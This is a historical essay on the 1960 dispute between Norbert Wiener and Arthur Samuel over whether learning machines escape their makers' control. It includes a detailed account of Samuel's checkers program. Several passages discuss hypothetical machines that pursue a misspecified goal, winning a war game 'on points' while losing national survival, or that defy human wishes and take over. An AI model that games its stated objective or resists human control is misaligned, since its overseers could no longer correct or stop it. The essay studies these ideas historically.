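# The argument that alarm about computer automation does science and society a disservice

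## Who called alarm about automation a disservice, and when?

For almost as long as electronic computers have existed, some experts have warned the public about them, and other experts have replied that the warnings themselves do damage. Arthur Samuel, an American engineer who wrote one of the first computer programs that learned from experience, gave an early and blunt version of that reply in 1981. He was then at Stanford University, reviewing some old papers by the mathematician Norbert Wiener for a collected edition. In a draft, Samuel (1981) wrote that people who took Wiener's view were doing "science and civilization a disservice in flaying the computer for man's failings". The two men had already argued about the matter in print in 1960.

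### Automatic factories and electronic brains

Automation is the use of machines to do work or make decisions previously left to people. Wiener often called it "automatization". In the 1950s the public associated it mainly with the automatic factory, an image Wiener had helped shape. In 1949 he wrote an essay for the *New York Times* predicting "the factory substantially without employees", but the editor turned it down. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter critical of such predictions, describes the essay.

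The other popular idea was the "electronic brain". In 1949 Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive, published the first popular book on computer technology, *Giant Brains: Or, Machines That Think*. *Conjoined Twins*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, explains that Berkeley's standard for thinking was very low. A machine counted as a mechanical brain if it handled information, moved it from one part of itself to another and had flexible control over the order of its operations. By that standard a box with two light bulbs, a few relays and a pair of paper tape readers was a thinking machine, and Berkeley published instructions for building one at home. John von Neumann, who first described the basic design of the modern computer, avoided calling computers brains, although he did describe them as having "organs" and a "memory".

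A newspaper reader who came across the phrase "electronic brain" could not tell whether it meant a payroll machine or one that might someday think for itself. Headlines added to the confusion. One clipping, which Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces with its photograph of Wiener, is headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil". As late as 1964, in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interviewer asked Wiener whether computers would someday get the upper hand over men. Wiener said this was a danger if people were not realistic, and he complained that the word "machine" had "bamboozled" some of them into losing sight of what machines can and cannot do.

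### Wiener and cybernetics

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was a child prodigy who became professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He coined the word "cybernetics" and made it famous with his book *Cybernetics* (1948), whose subtitle defines the subject as control and communication in the animal and the machine. Its central idea is that a living body and a self-correcting machine can reach a goal in the same way. Each acts, takes in information about the result, compares the result with the goal and adjusts the next action, a loop engineers call feedback. A hand reaching for a cup and a thermostat both work this way. The publisher's note to *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener's later book for general readers, lists the components of cybernetics as engineering, the study of the nervous system and statistical mechanics, the physics of very large numbers of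 particles.

Wiener worried publicly from the beginning about the field he had helped to start. In *Cybernetics*, he wrote that the field's founders stood in "a moral position which is, to say the least, not very comfortable". Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints the passage.

Wiener gave his best-known warning eleven years later, in a lecture on 27 December 1959 at the Chicago meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association's journal *Science* printed a version on 6 May 1960. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines that learn can arrive at strategies their makers did not foresee, and can act on them faster than anyone can step in. His main example was checkers (draughts). He reported that IBM had machines that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, could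 beat the person who programmed them, and he concluded that they "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

The man who had made IBM's checkers player was Arthur Samuel.

### Samuel and the checkers program

Samuel (1901–1990) came to computers late, after eighteen years at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where he worked mainly on electron tubes. He moved to the University of Illinois in 1946 and decided there to try writing a program that could beat the world checkers champion. Samuel (1983) recalled in a talk, *AI, Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, that he began writing it for a machine that did not yet exist and made up the instructions as he needed them. He joined IBM in 1949 and recalled that the company disapproved of an engineer wasting its time on checkers. When he was about to demonstrate the program on the IBM 701, the company's president,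 Thomas J. Watson Sr., remarked that the demonstration would raise the price of IBM stock by 15 points. The demonstration did raise the price by that much, according to *Professor Arthur Samuel* (1990), the Stanford obituary by his colleagues.

Samuel's checkers program mattered because it learned, changing its later behaviour in light of earlier results. Checkers players had long published games annotated to distinguish good moves from bad. The program replayed games from one such collection and adjusted its criteria for choosing a move until its choices matched the experts' as often as possible. In 1961 it beat the Connecticut state champion, then the fourth-ranked player in the country. McCarthy and Feigenbaum (1990), in *Arthur Samuel*, judged that nobody did better work on making computers learn from 1949 to the late 1960s. They were friends writing an obituary, but they were also two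 of the founders of artificial intelligence and knew the work of others in the field. They added that Samuel was realistic about how far AI still was from human-level intelligence.

Wiener had cited Samuel's program as evidence that machines escape their makers' control, and Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that it produces only what someone has put into it. Wiener died in 1964, according to Monoskop's *Norbert Wiener*. Samuel retired from IBM in 1966, went to Stanford, and was still thinking about the argument fifteen years later.

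### The drafts of March 1981

The occasion was an edition of Wiener's *Collected Works* with commentaries by specialists. Its editor, the mathematician P. R. Masani of the University of Pittsburgh, sent Samuel some material in January 1981. Two of Samuel's computer files from that March survive, dated one day apart.

The file of 3 March holds a draft comment on Wiener's short 1952 paper, "The Future of Automatic Machinery". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, called it "a level-headed assessment" and noted with approval that Wiener saw no great harm in computers at that date. He wrote that Wiener later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", citing the 1960 *Science* article as an example of the later papers. He thought it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see his fears prove "largely unjustified".

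The file of 4 March opens with a letter in which Samuel told Masani that he had revised the comments and hoped they would be acceptable. He had found it "very difficult to differ with Professor Wiener as much as I do" and still write a satisfactory review. The revised comments are in the same file, on a separate titled page under Samuel's name. Samuel kept the phrase "paranoid obsession" and the charge of unjustified fears, but he now conceded a point to Wiener about who is to blame for what machines do. Wiener had written in 1952 that the dangers of the machine were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel added that this conclusion was still valid, although computers had since grown far more complex.

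The "disservice" sentence appears among loose passages between the letter and the revised text, not in either version of the comments. These passages follow the command at which the typesetting program stops, so they would not have printed with the letter. They look like rejected drafts of the review. In the passage containing the "disservice" sentence, Samuel misspells Wiener's name every time, which he does not do in the finished text. He writes that computers were closing the gap with the brain and that Wiener's obsession would have grown had he foreseen this. Samuel then says he "still feels strongly" that those who follow Wiener's point of view "as put forth in this paper" are doing a disservice.

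The paper in question is most likely the *Science* article. The word "still" fits, because Samuel had last said something similar in public in 1960. It is almost certainly not the 1952 paper, since Samuel had praised that one and endorsed its conclusion. The identification is not certain, because the fragment begins with comparisons between computer and brain, and Samuel was also writing for Masani about another of Wiener's 1960 papers, "The Brain and the Machine".

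Nobody can say for certain why Samuel dropped the sentence. The letter suggests that he was trying to be civil in a dead colleague's memorial edition, so he may have cut a harsh line he still believed. But he may also have changed his mind. In September 1984, in *Comments on 53i, 53j, and 54c*, which discusses three more of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1984) conceded that Wiener's "timely warnings" might have prevented some of the troubles Wiener foresaw.

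The edition came out in 1985 as Wiener's *Cybernetics, science, and society*, a volume of over a thousand pages that Masani edited for MIT Press. In it, Samuel has about three pages on a group of five papers that includes the one from 1952, and about one page on the *Science* article. Masani follows that page with about five of his own on the same article. The 1981 drafts don't show which wording survived into those pages, so anyone who quotes the "disservice" sentence ought to quote it as a draft.

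The dates also do not fit well with the story Samuel told in all these versions, of a sensible Wiener in 1952 and an obsessed one later. Wiener had declared his moral discomfort in 1948. In a 1949 essay that the *New York Times* turned down, he foresaw an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". In December 1953, only a year after the period Samuel admired, he told readers of the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* that an automated economy could not arrive without serious dislocation (in Samuel's own 1984 summary). The calm paper came in the middle of a long run of warnings. The weight Wiener put on learning programs, Samuel's own subject, is what stands out in 1960.

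### What the charge consists of

Samuel packed a good deal into one sentence, and it is easier to judge taken apart. Read together with his reply of 1960, it makes four claims:

1. Machines have no purposes of their own.
2. When a machine does harm, people are at fault.
3. Blaming the computer harms science.
4. Blaming the computer harms society.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. Even if machines have no purposes and people are always at fault, it doesn't follow that warnings do harm, since a warning can be wrong about who or what is to blame and still lead people to take the right precaution. Human fault also doesn't follow from a machine's lack of purpose, since landslides have no purposes either and sometimes nobody is to blame for them.

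The charge also depends on Samuel's assumption that Wiener's followers blamed the computer, and he named none of them. If they were complaining about the people who build and use computers, they were saying much the same as Samuel and were not attacking the computer.

Samuel had argued for the claim about purposes at some length in 1960, but he offered no support for the two claims about harm. In particular, he did not say in the letter to Masani, the loose passages or the finished comments that alarm had misdirected anyone's research, cost a laboratory its funding or put students off the field. Two years later, when he did discuss threats to research in artificial intelligence, he first raised complacency, because he feared that people had begun to think the science was finished.

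The disservice to "civilization" is hardly clearer and could mean two things. Frightened people might forgo the benefits of computers, which would have troubled Samuel, who credited the computer with "a very large positive contribution to man's progress". Or a society that blames its machines might fail to hold the people who run them responsible. Samuel's phrase "man's failings" suggests the second meaning, a complaint Wiener could have agreed with.

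## What did Wiener warn of, and did he blame the machines?

Samuel's charge is fair to Wiener only if Wiener blamed computers for what people did with them. Wiener's 1960 *Science* article is the obvious place to check, because Samuel singled it out and Wiener kept repeating and extending its argument until he died.

### The argument of the 1960 article

Wiener began by rejecting an opinion he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. He also rejected the conclusion he said people often drew from it, that a machine must always remain under human control, open at any moment to interference or a change of policy. The conclusion can be false even if the opinion is true, because a person can write every instruction a machine follows and still be unable to stop it in time.

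Wiener worried mainly that people would understand their machines too late. He allowed that they can perhaps come to understand any machine they build eventually, but if they work out what it was doing only after it has finished, their criticism can't prevent anything. Similarly, a driver who relies on his senses to tell him when to brake may hit the wall before he can react. The machine doesn't have to be clever for this to happen. Wiener pointed out that machines no more intelligent than people often outdo them at a task simply by being faster and more precise.

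Learning adds a second difficulty, which Wiener explained using checkers. The simplest game-playing program scores each legal move by a fixed formula, a weighted sum of such things as pieces won or lost, mobility and command of the board, and plays the move with the highest score. An opponent who finds a trick that beats it once can use the trick forever. A learning program stops from time to time and resets the weights to fit its past wins better than its losses. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short 1964 book on cybernetics and religion, Wiener gave an example in which the weights for command, mobility and number of pieces might be 10, 3 and 2 instead of 9, 4 and 4. The programmer supplies the list of factors but may not have chosen the final weights or foreseen the resulting play.

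Wiener concluded from this that such programs escape their makers' full control, but that conclusion was hasty. Samuel could not predict his program's moves, but he could end the game whenever he liked, and losing at checkers did him no harm. Wiener later reported that Samuel, who admitted he was no expert, could beat the program again after a little instruction and practice. The program is good evidence that a maker can lose the ability to predict what his machine will do, but no evidence that he can lose the ability to stop it. To support that second claim, Wiener needed cases where machines acted faster and more was at stake.

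Wiener compared people in charge of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient may have good muscles and motor nerves, yet he cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. Wiener thought the people in charge could similarly have a working off switch but no way of knowing when to use it. He also cited the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he does not know the charm to stop it. Wiener remarked that if the boy had looked for the charm in his master's books, he might have drowned before finding it.

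Wiener's industrial example is weaker. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, he may be bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. But six months is long enough for a person to notice unsold bottles piling up, so an owner ruined in that way is at fault for not looking.

The most serious example was nuclear war. Wiener thought it quite possible that planners would use learning machines to decide when to launch the weapons. A machine could not learn this from experience, because enough nuclear wars to learn from would probably leave nobody alive. Programmers would have to train it on a war game, as armies train their officers, and a war game needs rules for who has won. If those rules left out something the country cared about, the machine might well find a policy that won "a nominal victory on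 points" and lost everything else, including national survival. In this example the machine works correctly, and the error is in the rules it was given.

Wiener retold several folk tales about magic to make the point that machines, like the magic in these stories, are literal-minded. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father uses a talisman to wish for £200 and promptly receives it as compensation for his son's death in an accident at work. Wiener therefore wrote, in his best-known sentence, that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He was referring to a machine whose action is so fast and irrevocable that we cannot usefully interfere once we have started it, a condition that is easy to miss when the sentence is quoted alone. Samuel's reply in *Science*, in the extract that Today in Science History prints, begins "A machine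 is not a genie", as if Wiener had claimed that computers were magical.

Wiener also wrote that slavery is bad because it is cruel, but that it is self-contradictory too, because the owner wants a slave who is both intelligent and obedient. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote. He thought many clever Greek philosophers must have run the lives of the duller Romans who owned them. As machines operate at higher levels, he warned, they bring closer the catastrophe foretold by the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, in which machines take control of mankind.

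### Which premises are about people

Without the passage on slavery, the article's argument comes to this:

1. A learning machine can arrive at a policy that its makers did not foresee. (About machines.)
2. A machine can act faster than people can follow what it is doing. (About machines, as compared with people.)
3. A machine works toward the goal people have set for it and gives no weight to anything they left out. (About machines.)
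4. People often state a goal incompletely, or put in a measurable substitute for what they want. (About people.)
5. People can correct a machine only if they learn in time that it is going wrong. (About people.)
6. People will use such machines where nobody can undo a mistake, as in nuclear war. (About people.)

A machine that works exactly as designed can cause a disaster nobody wanted, unless people give it the right purpose beforehand or keep the means to step in.

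Wiener's argument hardly needs the first premise, though it gets the most attention. Neither the broom in the tale nor the bottle factory learns anything, and a fast machine with a wrong goal is enough to cause trouble. Learning strengthens the fifth premise, because the designer no longer understands many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions. So proving that machines are never original, as Samuel tried to do in his reply, would weaken Wiener's case without defeating it. Wiener even concedes something to Samuel in the third premise, since the trouble comes from what people put in.

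The sixth premise was the least secure. Wiener's article gave no evidence that any government meant to hand a launch decision to a learning machine. In *God and Golem, Inc.* he said only that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that Russia or the United States was toying with the idea. He told U.S. News & World Report in 1964 that he would be very surprised if nobody was considering it. He was guessing what military planners would do, and he had a low opinion of them. A reader who thought better of them could accept everything Wiener wrote about machines and still not be alarmed.

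### Where Wiener put the fault

Wiener wrote about the subject for some fifteen years, and his statements about fault are fairly consistent. The earliest full statement is "The Machine Age", an essay he wrote for the *New York Times* in 1949. According to Markoff (2013), in *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots*, the Sunday editor asked for a rewrite, and the paper then asked Wiener to resend the first draft so that it could combine the two. Wiener was travelling in Mexico by then and gave up on the essay as too much trouble. Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar, found the second draft in the MIT archives in 2012.

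In that draft Wiener predicted that machines would do "what we ask them to do" and not what we ought to ask. He appealed to the wisdom of folk tales, which he rated far above the books of sociologists. He wrote that the sages agree that people who get all the power they want are more likely to use it wrongly than rightly, and more likely to use it stupidly than intelligently. He ended by saying that people could either be humble and live well with the help of machines, or "be arrogant and die". Wiener saw the main danger as human arrogance and stupidity.

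The 1952 paper attributed the danger to human failings, in the line that Samuel endorsed. Samuel recalled in *Comments on 53i, 53j, and 54c* that in December 1952 Wiener also objected to other people's extravagant claims about what computers would do, citing some remarks by Bertrand Russell as an extreme example.

Wiener returned to responsibility in the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, where he wrote that a man who throws the problem of his responsibility onto a machine will "find it coming back seated on the whirlwind". Bynum, a philosopher of computer ethics, quotes the passage in *Norbert Wiener's Vision* and reads Wiener as saying that people should never trust machines with critical decisions. The words he quotes are milder. Wiener objected to people transferring a choice between good and evil to a machine "without continuing to accept a full responsibility for that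 choice". That wording would let someone delegate the choice as long as he still accepted full responsibility for it.

In the same book, Wiener also criticized owners and their incentives. He predicted that industry would adopt the new tools wherever they promised an immediate profit, whatever long-term damage they did, as the lumber and mining industries had done before.

Wiener's fullest account is in *God and Golem, Inc.*, which describes a type of engineer or organiser he called the gadget worshiper. He expected to find such people under communism as readily as under free enterprise. The gadget worshiper is impatient with human beings because they are undependable, and is delighted to find a mechanical subordinate that is fast and never talks back. Wiener suspected that the gadget worshiper also wants to escape personal responsibility for a dangerous decision by placing it on chance,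 on his superiors, or on a device that nobody fully understands but everybody presumes to be objective, though he admitted this motive was hard to establish in any given case. He compared this with shipwrecked sailors drawing lots to decide whom to eat, with giving blank cartridges to some of a firing squad, and with the defence of Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who organised deportations to the death camps. He thought the official who pushes the button in the next atomic war would salve his conscience the same way.

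He also explained why a war game might have the wrong rules. Experts who conjecture the least damage from a nuclear war look patriotic. If such a war makes no sense at all, armies and navies lose much of their purpose, and missile companies lose a market that is ideal because the customer can use the goods only once. People with interests like these, he wrote, would "ask for the £200" and forget to mention that the son should survive. This makes the fourth premise more specific than a charge of carelessness, because some of the people who write down the goal have a reason to leave things out.

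Wiener's remedies suggest that he did not blame the machines, since he would presumably have wanted fewer of them if he had. He belonged to a group designing artificial limbs, and he enthusiastically described a hand driven by the electrical signals in the stump of the forearm, with pressure gauges in the fingers to restore something like touch. He recommended a translation machine that would learn from an expert human critic. He also wanted machines to help pick out what a doctor would use in a diagnosis, but to leave the diagnosis to the doctor. He wrote that he would hate to ride in the first self-steering automobile unless it had a handle that let him take over when he saw a tree coming. He had less faith in "failsafe" devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly, because an engineer can build one only against a danger that somebody has already recognised.

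Wiener was blunter in his February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report. Asked about machines that would be smarter than people, he replied that if the man was not smarter than the machine, it was just too bad. "But that isn't our being assassinated by the machine," he said. "That will be suicide." He said the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness", or perhaps cowardice, an unwillingness to make decisions. He estimated that people used computers intelligently in 10 per cent of cases, and said that in many of the others they were trying "to buy intelligence that isn't there". He gave no basis for the figure. Asked whether machines could declare war and doom mankind, he said they could if we let them, but obviously wouldn't unless we created a setup by which they would.

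In the same issue of the magazine, Robert Fano, who ran a large computing project at MIT, made the point that Samuel would make in 1981. Fano said a computer could be dangerous in irresponsible hands, but so could a knife, and nobody would think of banning knives. Wiener could have agreed that the user would be at fault, but he would have disputed the comparison, because a computer, unlike a knife, can keep going after its user stops.

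### Passages in which the machine takes over

Samuel had grounds, though, for saying that Wiener warned about the machines themselves. In his 1960 article, Wiener treated Butler's prophecy as a real possibility that comes closer as machines improve. He was harsher in the essay that Markoff published. He wrote that every degree of independence we give a machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes", that the genie would not willingly go back in the bottle, and that we had no reason to expect such machines "to be well disposed to us". This passage comes almost directly after his remark that machines will do what we ask.

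These are two different dangers. A literal-minded machine carries out a bad order exactly as given, so the fault lies with whoever gave the order. A defiant machine does something other than what it was told, and the fault then seems to lie with the machine, or at least it is easy to talk as though it did. A reader who remembered only the genie could fairly say that Wiener blamed computers.

Wiener seems never to have settled how the two fit together. In the 1954 passages that Bynum quotes, he divided the dangers by type of machine. A machine that cannot learn would be completely literal-minded, while one that can learn would "in no way be obliged" to decide as we should have decided. Ten years later, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, he expected learning machines to be literal-minded as well. One can reconcile the two statements by separating ends from means. A learning machine keeps the goal in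 its program but reaches it in a way that nobody expected and somebody may hate. The checkers player, whose only goal was to win at checkers, fits this description, and so does the war machine. On this reading, "defiance" is a dramatic word for unforeseen means, and the machine has no will of its own. I think Wiener's examples support this reading, though not all of his sentences do.

The example of the Greek slave is harder to fit in, because a slave has wishes of his own from the start. But Wiener used the slave again in *God and Golem, Inc.*, for a different purpose. He wrote that the gadget-minded imagine machines will relieve them of difficult thinking, as a philosopher slave might have done for his Roman master, and he called this "palpably false". Here the fault lies with the master, who would like to stop thinking. Wiener also placed the fault with people in the 1964 interview, where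 he said that machines would not learn more than people for a long time, if ever, and that if they did it would be "because we have ceased to learn".

Wiener's line about machines that might not be well disposed to us comes from 1949, and his remark about suicide comes from the last months of his life. If his view of who was at fault changed at all, it shifted toward blaming people. Throughout, he mixed careful argument with lurid comparisons, and those comparisons make it easy to call him an alarmist.

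Wiener blames the computer in some of his rhetoric but in very little of his argument. Samuel's complaint would be fair against a follower who took up only the rhetoric.

### Being outwitted and giving up

In October 1964, the business magazine *Fortune* published a long article on artificial intelligence by Gilbert Burck that separated these fears more clearly than either man did. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) listed three main fears about computers. One was mass unemployment, which the magazine had dismissed earlier in the same series. Another was that computers would become intelligent enough to leave most people in a humiliating and inferior position. The third was that the computer's neat, clean decisions would tempt people into giving up the important decisions, including moral and social ones.

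Burck noticed that the second and third fears conflict. If computers ever surpassed human brainpower in the broad sense, he argued, their judgments would be better too, so there would be no practical reason to worry about people who relied on them. Wiener's article has an answer to this. Intelligence in pursuing a goal does not guarantee that the goal is right. A machine that is better at winning a war game does a country no good if the game has the wrong rules, and its greater skill may only make the country more certain to lose.

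Burck found that researchers disagreed widely about whether computers would outwit people. Herbert Simon still stood by his 1957 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and Marvin Minsky of MIT expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years. Samuel thought building a reasonable facsimile of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck also cited an estimate that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. His own figures come to far less. Ten billion cells with 100 connections each would cost about $10.5 billion, and even with 10,000 connections each, the total would be only about $1 trillion.

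Samuel also explained to Burck why he could lose to his own program. He said the program used no knowledge unavailable to a person, but its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. Samuel, who had tried to refute Wiener, meant this to play down the machine's abilities, but it is also a fair statement of Wiener's second premise.

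The third fear was treated with more respect. The psychologist Ulric Neisser told Burck that machines which really thought as people do would be no more frightening than people, but he worried because computers did not think that way. They were single-minded and could deal only with situations the programmer had anticipated, which did not matter in technical work but mattered a great deal in military, moral or government decisions. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler had recently argued in *Science* that computers encouraged people to escape from responsibility. They worried, for example, that a routine calculation of the route for a new highway would leave out the ugliness the road might create, and that military systems would react too fast for the people nominally in charge to make any judgment.

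Burck thought this a one-sided case, based on supposition instead of experience, and he reported some computer people's wry complaint that it assumed computer owners were vastly stupid or bent on destroying themselves. But he granted that it made a valid point and that "only fools" would not pause over it. His main reassurance was that most computers belonged to businesses, and a company that left its judgment to a machine would soon lose out to smarter competitors. This is a reasonable answer to Wiener's bottle factory but not to the button, since a country that left that decision to a machine might have no chance to correct a mistake. For that case, Burck could report only that military and computer experts were already studying the problem of speed.

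## Can a machine do anything that people did not put into it?

Arthur Samuel argued that a machine cannot do anything that people did not put into it. He made this argument in a 1960 reply to Wiener, which he called a refutation. His position was surprising because a year earlier he had reported that a computer could learn to play checkers better than the person who programmed it.

### The reply of 1960

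In the passage printed by Today in Science History, Samuel says that, barring an occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. Freethink quotes the same sentence with the words "Wiener, to the contrary" in the middle, so Samuel was disputing Wiener by name.

Samuel knew that a good program can seem to have intentions. A checkers program that keeps crowding its opponent's pieces, for example, looks as though it is trying to trap them. He argued that some of a machine's apparent intentions, such as the intention to win, are the programmer's own, specified in advance. The machine derives the rest, called "subsidiary intentions", from the programmer's by following rules the programmer also specified. Crowding the opponent would be one of these.

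Wiener had ranked game-playing machines in levels, which he compared to Bertrand Russell's theory of logical types. Programs that learn from past games are one level above those with fixed weights, and a machine at a higher level might also judge how much of the past is still relevant. Wiener saw no definite limit to the levels engineers could reach. Samuel accepted this ranking and agreed that programs might come to revise the rules by which they formed their subsidiary intentions, and even that one machine might design a better one. But he insisted that a machine could do none of this until someone had told it how. Anyone who thought otherwise, he wrote, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

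That choice leaves out the case Wiener cared about most. The bottle factory in his article has no will and can be explained without magic, yet it ruins its owner. The other half of the dilemma is also weaker than it looks. Many philosophers think that a person's choices have causes, like everything else, and are still the person's own. And if a purpose that came from somewhere else can't be one's own, it is hard to see how people have any of their own, since nobody chooses their parents or schooling. Samuel may well have been right that the computers of 1960 had no wills, but the fact that somebody had programmed them was not enough to show it.

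The public got a simpler version of this reassurance. Freethink reproduces a 1960 newspaper page with the headline "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World". When people say that a machine does only what someone put into it, they may be talking about where its behaviour comes from, whether anyone can predict it, whether anyone can stop it, or who is responsible for the results. The answers to these questions can differ. For example, an arsonist who starts a forest fire is to blame for all of it, even though he can't predict where it will spread or put it out.

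Samuel's own program is a good test, because he wrote down in detail what he had put into it.

### How the checkers program worked

In the *IBM Journal* for July 1959, Samuel estimated that exploring every path through a game of checkers would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices. A machine making three choices every billionth of a second would need 10²¹ centuries. So his program looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions, and used the scores to choose its move. It normally looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's turn as one move. It looked further when a capture or an exchange was pending, because a score taken halfway through an exchange means little, but never beyond 20 moves. On an IBM 704 computer, it usually took about 30 seconds to move.

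The program could not simply choose the move that might lead to the highest score, because the opponent would have to cooperate. Suppose one move allows replies that lead to scores of +8 and −5, and another allows replies that lead to +2 and +1. A sensible opponent would choose the reply worth −5 after the first move and the one worth +1 after the second, so the program plays the second move. It applied this rule at every level, working back from the far end of the look-ahead. This "minimax" procedure gave it a move and a revised score for the current position.

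The score itself was a weighted sum, which Samuel called the scoring polynomial:

score = P + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆

P is the program's advantage in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary pieces. Each x is usually a small whole number showing how far the program is ahead or behind on one feature of the position, such as mobility. Each w is the weight of that feature. Samuel supplied 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time and kept the rest in reserve. When a feature had repeatedly proved the least useful of the 16, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and brought in the next one.

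Samuel tried two ways of making the program learn. In the simpler one, the program stored the positions it had encountered along with their scores. If a stored score came from searching three moves ahead, and the program reached that position at the end of another three-move search, it was in effect searching six moves ahead. With about 53,000 positions on tape, it played like a better-than-average novice.

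The other method changed the weights. Samuel needed something to correct them against, but the program's only measure of a good position was the score it was trying to improve. He noticed that the quality of the scoring matters less the further ahead the program looks, so a score computed by looking ahead was more reliable than one computed on the spot. The program could then use the look-ahead score to correct the immediate one.

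This example of such a correction uses invented numbers and only two features. Mobility has a weight of 16 and control of the centre has a weight of 4. The two sides have equal pieces, and the program is 2 ahead on mobility and 1 behind in the centre, so it scores the position at 2 × 16 − 1 × 4 = 28. At its next turn, it looks ahead from the new position and gets a score of 10. The difference, which Samuel called delta, is −18, so the first score was probably too high.

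For each feature, the program kept a running correlation between −1 and +1, recording how well the sign of that feature's contribution had matched the sign of delta. Say it stands at 0.40 for mobility and 0.20 for the centre. Mobility had made the position look good, which was a mistake, so its correlation moves a sixteenth of the way toward −1:

0.40 − 1.40/16 = 0.3125

The centre had made the position look bad, which was right, so its correlation moves a sixteenth of the way toward +1:

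0.20 + 0.80/16 = 0.25

As the program gained experience, the steps shrank, eventually to 1/256.

The program sets each feature's weight from its correlation. The feature with the highest correlation gets a fixed maximum weight, 16 in this example. For any other feature, the program divides the highest correlation by that feature's correlation, rounds down to a whole number n, and divides the maximum weight by 2ⁿ. Before the correction the ratio was 2, so the centre had a quarter of the maximum weight, or 4. The ratio is now 1.25, which rounds down to 1, so the centre gets half, or 8. With the new weights, the program would score the old position at 32 − 8 = 24, which is still too high but closer to 10.

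To get enough games, Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights as it played, while Beta kept one set for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta copied its weights. If Alpha did badly too many times, usually three, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero to get it out of what was presumably a dead end.

### What came out

The learning was erratic at first. In an opening series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. At least 20 different features held the top weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed, so the program treated a former advantage as a disadvantage, or the reverse. Some fairly good amateurs who played it during the third quarter of the series agreed that it was "tricky but beatable". Samuel made several changes, and in the first 28 games of a second series Alpha won 18, lost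 four and drew six. After 13 or 14 of those games, the program had detected that many of the features had started with the wrong sign.

Samuel concluded that a program could learn to outplay its author in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, so Wiener's figure of 10 to 20 hours was, if anything, too high.

Outplaying Samuel was a modest feat, but it is enough to show that the author's own skill does not limit the program's. Samuel can't have put better play than his own into the program, in the ordinary sense of the words, because he didn't have it to put in. People later exaggerated the program's strength. In 1962 it won a single, well-publicized game against a player named Robert Nealey. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls the win historic, but says that the program never lived up to its billing and that the exaggeration left a false impression that checkers was solved.

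Samuel did put in the rules of the game, a list of features, a procedure for correcting the weights, and the information that having more pieces than the opponent is good. The last of these is the best evidence for his side of the argument. The program could change the weight or sign of any other term, but Samuel fixed the sign of the piece advantage himself and called it, in effect, one of the instructions defining the machine's task. If he had reversed it, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and would have kept getting better at that game without ever discovering that it was the wrong one.

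So whether the slogan is true of the checkers program depends on what counts as putting something in. In one sense, whoever wrote the rules of chess put in every game that anybody will ever play, including the world champion's. If Samuel meant it in that sense, he was right, but nothing a computer did could have proved him wrong. If he meant that a person must have known or chosen what comes out, his own program was a counterexample, because it had corrected signs that people had set wrongly.

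The British physicist Donald MacKay saw subsidiary purposes in machines before Samuel did. Mendon-Plasek (2023), in *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, describes a 1949 report in which MacKay imagined an "artefact" that would collect information, draw fresh conclusions and take account of the effects of its own errors. MacKay thought it would develop subsidiary patterns of behaviour, or "purposes", that depended on its history. Samuel could have replied that the machine still acquires them by following rules, but a rule for learning from experience does very little until there is some experience, and the programmer doesn't necessarily supply that. Two copies of Samuel's checkers player could have ended up with different weights if they had played different opponents.

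Some researchers thought this was the main attraction. In 1955 Oliver Selfridge, who worked on machine pattern recognition, argued that learning programs might acquire actions their creators had neither programmed nor anticipated. Mendon-Plasek makes clear that Selfridge meant this as a recommendation. A learning program is useful largely because the programmer does not have to know everything that will need to go into it. That was part of the appeal, because people often can't explain what they know. Burck quoted a remark that a man who picks out a pattern is often unaware of how he did it. Samuel similarly complained in 1959 that programmers had to spell out methods "in minute and exact detail", and he hoped that learning would eventually spare them much of this work.

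Samuel (1981), in the drafts he wrote for Masani, expected computers to enter many of the fields that Wiener had thought closed to them. This would require, among other things, enough data to codify what Wiener had called "the whole experience of a lifetime". Such data come from people, so the slogan that a machine can do only what people put into it would still be true, though most of those people would not know they were putting anything into a machine.

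### Lovelace's objection and the problem of foresight

The slogan was more than a century old when Samuel used it. In 1843 Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician, published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what we know how to order it to perform.

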